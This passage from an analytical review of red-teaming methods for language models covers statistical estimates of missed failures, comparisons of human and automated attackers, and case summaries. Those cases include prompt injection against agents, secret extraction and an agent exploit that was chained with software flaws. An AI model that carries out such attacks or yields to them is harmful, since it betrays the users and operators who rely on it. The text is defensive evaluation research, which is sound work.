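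A deployed model can also fail when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small risks add up. The chance of at least one failure when each of n queries draws one reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Forecasts of this total from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, compared with 2.5 orders of magnitude for the simpler method.

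The main experiments missed harmful replies that used other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions, where failure meant choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of five percentage points.

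A red team can use such forecasts to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two attackers, one of which could write 10 to 100 times as many queries as the other on the same budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100.

These forecasts assume that the small sample and the later queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when people adapt their attacks to the target or users start using the model in new ways. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If a model fails only on requests in a rare language and the small sample contains none, those scores can't reveal the problem. The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude,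 so forecasts for billions of queries would rely on the line staying straight well beyond the range tested.

The method is also narrower than Chao1 because it forecasts how often a known behaviour will occur and doesn't estimate how many other kinds of failure exist.

### Keeping a random sample beside the search

A tester can avoid much of the trouble with adaptive sampling by keeping a separate random sample. Before the search begins, the tester chooses a source of attacks, such as an untrained attacker with a fixed list of objectives. The tester then uses part of the budget to draw independently from that source, which stays the same whatever the adaptive search finds. Good–Turing and Chao1 work as intended on the successes in this sample.

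The sample can also test how complete the adaptive search is. Suppose ten of 200 successes from the random source belong to types the adaptive search did not find. The search has then missed about 5% of the failures this source produces, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. If none of the 200 were new, the 3/n bound would put the missed share below 1.5%. These figures hold even if the adaptive search was repetitive or biased, because the random draws don't depend on it.

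That independence is lost if the adaptive search uses the random successes as starting points, because it will then find the same types of failure. The tester therefore needs fresh random draws for the comparison. The tester should also fix the sample size in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look complete would make the missed share seem too small.

Some adaptive searches already collect most of the data needed for this estimate. An epsilon-greedy bandit with ε = 0.1 chooses an arm at random on about 1,000 of every 10,000 queries. If the arms don't change, those pulls are a random sample from a fixed distribution, and the tester only has to record which ones they were. With a trained attacker, the tester can save copies during training and draw independent attacks from each. Each copy has a fixed distribution of attacks, so Good–Turing can estimate how likely its next attack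 is to reveal a new type of failure. If the estimate falls from one copy to the next while the random source keeps finding new types, the attacker has probably narrowed its range of attacks before finding all the target's failures.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose a similar comparison for software in a plan published in February, before they had results. They will run an adaptive fuzzer and a random one from the same starting inputs to test a claim that adaptive bias becomes small once the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. If that is true, the two fuzzers' estimates of how much code they can reach should agree at that point. They will also use artificial programs whose true totals they know, which avoids the circular comparison in Böhme's experiment.

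Red teams should be wary of borrowing that stopping rule, because a converged attacker can meet it just by repeating itself. Such an attacker has no singletons or doubletons, so the two counts are equal. The worked example, with 12 singletons and eight doubletons, hasn't reached that point.

The main drawback of a random sample is its low success rate. Zymet and colleagues' random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time on Llama-3-70B, a rate at which 1,000 queries would yield about 88 successes. An attacker that succeeds 1% of the time, like Beutel and colleagues' untrained one, would yield ten. If none of those ten were of a new type, that would only show that the search had missed less than about 26% of what the source produces. On a robust target, a useful random sample could easily require more queries than the adaptive search it is meant to check.

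The source of a sample matters as much as its size. Draws from an attacker model show what that model can find, while real conversations would give more information about ordinary use and less about determined attackers. Mixing several sources would cover a wider range, but no number of draws will reveal a failure type that none of the sources can produce.

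## What automated searches miss

A search can report a failure only if four conditions hold. Someone must have listed that kind of failure as an objective, the attacker must be able to write an attack that triggers it, the test must include the part of the product where it occurs, and the judge must recognise it. If each condition independently ruled out 10% of failures, the search could find about 66% of them. A bigger query budget would not recover the rest, because it helps only when the attacker could write the right attack but has not yet done so.

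### Failures missing from the list

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A search that works through a list of forbidden requests would probably have missed this, because nobody had to request anything forbidden. A judge that read only a transcript would have seen an ordinary reply. Now that people know about the problem, developers can add it to the list and test for it automatically.

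Human testers miss some risks too. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, partly because the organisations did little user research. More than half of the interviewees had under a year of experience, and all were between 20 and 35. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but it is a reason not to treat the risks human testers find as a complete list for checking an automated search.

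Chouldechova and colleagues cite a broader argument that red-teaming of any kind cannot properly assess harms that arise once people use a system in society.

### Failures the judge cannot recognise

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people attacked AI agents and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The program was sometimes wrong, so human judges ruled on appeals. Competitors presumably appealed when the program had marked a successful attack as a failure. An automated search uses the incorrect result and moves away from an attack that worked.

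Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to starting red-teaming with a ready-made classifier. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise a failure easily, the developer could use it to filter the model's training data or replies, and red-teaming adds little. That is too strong, since a search can help to find the filter's mistakes. But a search that relies on the same classifier will not find the failures that the classifier misses.

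Their alternative has three steps:

1. **Explore.** The program collects a large sample of the target's ordinary outputs, sorts them into clusters by their embeddings, and draws evenly from each cluster, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones.
2. **Establish.** People read the sample, decide what counts as a failure and label the outputs. The researchers train a classifier on the labels.
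3. **Exploit.** Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to draw replies that this classifier flags, with a bonus for varied prompts.

The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-3, looking for obviously false statements. They had planned to label statements as true or false, but when they read the outputs, they found that many were opinions, or too vague or obscure to count as either, so they added a third label, "neither". Of 20,000 statements, 60% were true by common knowledge, 22% were false and 18% were neither.

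The extra label changed what the attacker learned to write. For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained another attacker with a classifier built from an existing set of true and false claims. That attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labeled false. The attacker trained with the new classifier wrote prompts about American politics and drew replies on subjects that often attract misinformation.

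The comparison does not isolate the effect of the third label, because the two classifiers also learned from different text. Two annotators gave the same label only 60.5% of the time, and in 11.7% of cases one chose "true" and the other "false". The exploration was also narrower than "from scratch" in the paper's title suggests, because the researchers had already chosen falsehood as the subject and prompted the model for interesting facts.

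Sampling a model's ordinary outputs may miss rare failures, and it cannot find failures that appear only under attack. In a separate experiment on toxic text, Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl. A sample of that size has a 45% chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 sentences.

### Attacks the attacker cannot write

Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and three runs each to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios. The two models made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the agent was safe in the harder scenarios.

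GPT-Red also has limits, some of them deliberate. When it plants instructions for an agent, it can change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, so it can't find attacks that need planted text in two separate tool responses. When it tries to get a model to break its content rules, a filter rejects any attack that doesn't resemble a plausible user conversation. These restrictions keep the attacks realistic, but the filter also excludes any failures that an unusual conversation would expose.

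Other gaps come from an automated attacker's knowledge or design. GCG, for example, optimises one prompt and cannot plan a conversation. Evidence about languages is weaker. Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI, warns that robustness to attacks from one training loop may not carry over to new languages or longer interactions. The warning is plausible, and Appen has collected 52,272 harm ratings in US English and Mexican Spanish to study the language question, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

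Specialist knowledge is a clearer problem. The attacker may need it to know what dangerous technical help would look like, and the judge may need it to tell whether an answer would work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with a team that combined biosecurity expertise and red-teaming skills. The team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It used manual and automated techniques and had access that outsiders lack, so the reports don't show how many of the problems an automated search would have missed.

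### Failures of the whole product

A product can fail even when the model inside it behaves as intended. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the testers found two new security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit. They combined these conventional software flaws with an attack on the AI agent to build an exploit that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

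This failure depended on software around the model, so a search that only sends prompts to the model could not have found it. A list of software flaws would not have been enough either, because the flaws looked harmless without the attack on the agent. The UK team also found that OpenAI had misconfigured its products in ways that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

Automation can still help in such tests. The CAISI team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. An automated attacker can also break a whole product if someone connects it to that product and gives it a goal. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another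 customer's order.

### Five hundred people against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human attackers with an automated search. Their competition offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted more than 500 people. Their evolutionary search used a language model to rewrite attacks. Both the people and the search tried 29 scenarios, where the goal was to make an agent follow planted instructions. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries in each. In each of the 29, at least one person succeeded.

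The people and the automated search put in very different amounts of effort. Several hundred people, usually fewer than 500, might try a scenario, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Suppose 300 people try each scenario and each has only a 2% chance of success. On average, one person would break fewer than one of the 29 scenarios, but the group would have a 99.8% chance of breaking any given scenario and about a 93% chance of breaking all of them.

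Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Nasr and colleagues expected the search to do much better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot from run to run. If each new run had a 20% chance of breaking any given scenario that the first run had missed, ten more runs would break about eight of the remaining nine. Nobody tested this, so the result shows that one run of this search missed attacks that people could find, but not that automated search in general was unable to find them.

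Nasr and colleagues also noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found, but Wallace and colleagues have since reported that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack. Other researchers found the same class independently at about the same time.

### The automation advantage

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public platform with 30 challenges that involve attacking a language model. People could type their attacks or send them from a program. People who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

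Users chose whether to automate, which makes the gap hard to interpret. People who can write a script may be better attackers anyway, and those who do write one are probably more persistent. On the other hand, a challenge that takes two minutes to solve doesn't need a script, so manual users got many of the easy successes. The researchers also had to infer who was automating from the timing, number and content of the messages. On several challenges, only a handful of people appear to have automated.

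Automated sessions could owe much of their advantage to making more attempts. They averaged 472.5, compared with eight for manual sessions. Across the platform, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation does best on tasks that reward systematic variation, and that people have an edge where a creative change of approach can solve the problem quickly. In one of their two examples, an automated session got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In the other, a person extracted a secret from a chatbot's instructions on the twelfth attempt.

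The success rates are more mixed. On the challenge used to illustrate human creativity, everyone who used automation succeeded, compared with 71% of those who worked by hand. Manual users did better on five challenges, but the gap on one was a single percentage point, and only about two people used automation on another. The evidence for a human advantage comes mainly from speed. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated users. But we would also expect this difference if people wrote scripts only after quick attempts had failed.

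### Why the two results can both be right

Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone in a large group could break a scenario, while Mulla and colleagues asked how often one person could. Most of the gap between manual and automated users in the Crucible results disappears if a challenge counts as solved when at least one user in the group solved it. Manual users succeeded 47.6% of the time as individuals, but as a group they solved 28 of the 30 challenges (93%). Automated users solved 29 as a group.

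"Automated" also means different things in the two studies. In the first, it means an evolutionary search that ran on its own. In the second, it means people using scripts, and 187 of the 347 cases Mulla and colleagues counted as automated also included manual sessions. The Crucible results are therefore partly evidence for combining people with programs. They don't show that the combination is best, since the mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time and the purely automated ones 76.9%. Some people may have combined methods because their first approach was failing.

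In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier public contest, compared with 13% for people. The accompanying paper describes these figures as average success rates, so the 13% appears to measure how often a typical human attack succeeded, not whether anyone in the contest did. It therefore does not contradict the 100% that Nasr and colleagues found for a group of people.

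GPT-Red's result is still a large advance, so the 69% from 2025 is now a poor guide to what the best automated attackers can do. But the contest supplied the scenarios and goals, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never explored.

### Spreading people out and adding new attacks

A large group of testers may not cover a wide range of failures. On Crucible, where people chose their own challenges, one very hard challenge drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. One user sent 37,698 messages. Human testers can concentrate their effort as heavily as a bandit algorithm does, though they may be drawn by a challenge's difficulty rather than by successful attacks.

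STAR, a method that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, tackles this by giving each tester a specific assignment. A program fills in a template with details such as the rule to break and the demographic group the attack should concern. The organisers can then spread testers evenly over the combinations, much as an evolutionary search spreads attacks over a grid. To address failures that a typical judge would not recognise, STAR also asks members of the group concerned to judge the replies, and it adds a round of review when judges disagree. The template has the same weakness as a grid, because testers receive no assignments for a property its designers left out.

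*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that researchers give to people with those they give to automated attackers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) divides auditing into tasks for AI alone, tasks where AI assists people, and tasks reserved for people. It draws on earlier studies which found that automation covers broad classes of risk but lacks the understanding of context needed to identify real-life harm.

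AutoRedTeamer, which Andy Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to widen the range of attacks the attacker can produce. One AI agent reads recent research papers and turns the attacks they describe into working code, which in bandit terms keeps adding arms. Another generates test cases from broad risk categories and chooses among the available attacks, using a memory of what has worked before. This helps the system cover published attacks, but it may still miss weaknesses that no paper describes.

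Later systems store more than a list of attacks. *Agent Hacks Agents* sorts earlier methods by what they keep for reuse: single prompts, archives, strategies, toolboxes or whole attack algorithms. Its own system also records the conditions under which an attack succeeds, so that the developer can see from each finding where to make the repair. These records could also help to distinguish a new weakness from a rewording of an old one. However, storing more information does not supply an objective that the search lacks or correct the judge's errors.

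### Which search finds what alone

To learn what one kind of search misses, researchers would have to run several kinds against the same target and list the failures that only one of them found. Very few studies come close to doing this, so the evidence is limited.

The closest study is *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026). Its attacks on AI agents in a simulated bank came from three sources: a model trained by reinforcement learning, a language-model agent that wrote and refined attacks, and seven human experts who worked for 144 hours in total. The researchers then tried every successful attack on every model. The table gives the share of tasks broken by the human attacks alone and by the attacks from all three sources combined, with the planted instructions supplied as ordinary text.

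| Target | Human attacks only | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly because, they say, the human figures cover 42 tasks and the pooled figures cover 45. But the pooled figure for GPT-5.4 mini is 83.3%, which matches 35 out of 42 tasks and no whole number out of 45, so the comparison may be fairer than they suggest. If both columns cover the same 42 tasks, the experts broke 20 on that model and the automated attackers broke 15 that the experts had missed.

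The other rows are weaker evidence about automation than they seem. The experts had broken all but one task on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 directly, while the automated attacks used on those two models were all developed on other targets.

The paper also doesn't list which tasks each attacker broke, so readers can't calculate the overlap needed for a capture–recapture estimate. On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated attackers could have broken anywhere from none to all 20 of the tasks the experts broke.

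*OpenRT* (2026) measures the success and diversity of many attack methods. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while another with a score above 0.70 succeeded 11% of the time. The paper sensibly recommends using both kinds of method, but neither score shows whether the less successful method found anything that the other missed.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) comes closer to counting distinct failures, although it compares versions of one search rather than different families of search. A fully optimised agent found five real attacks in 180 seconds, all of the same type. Three simple agents with 60 seconds each found three attacks of two types. We would expect this if optimisation narrows a search, but a difference of one type could easily be luck.

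Even two fixed attacks can expose different failures. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) planted two kinds of misleading text in tasks that four models had answered correctly without it. Every model failed some tasks only with the first kind and others only with the second. The paper could show this because it recorded both results for every task. Studies of adaptive searches could do the same by reporting which searches found each failure and how many queries each search had used.
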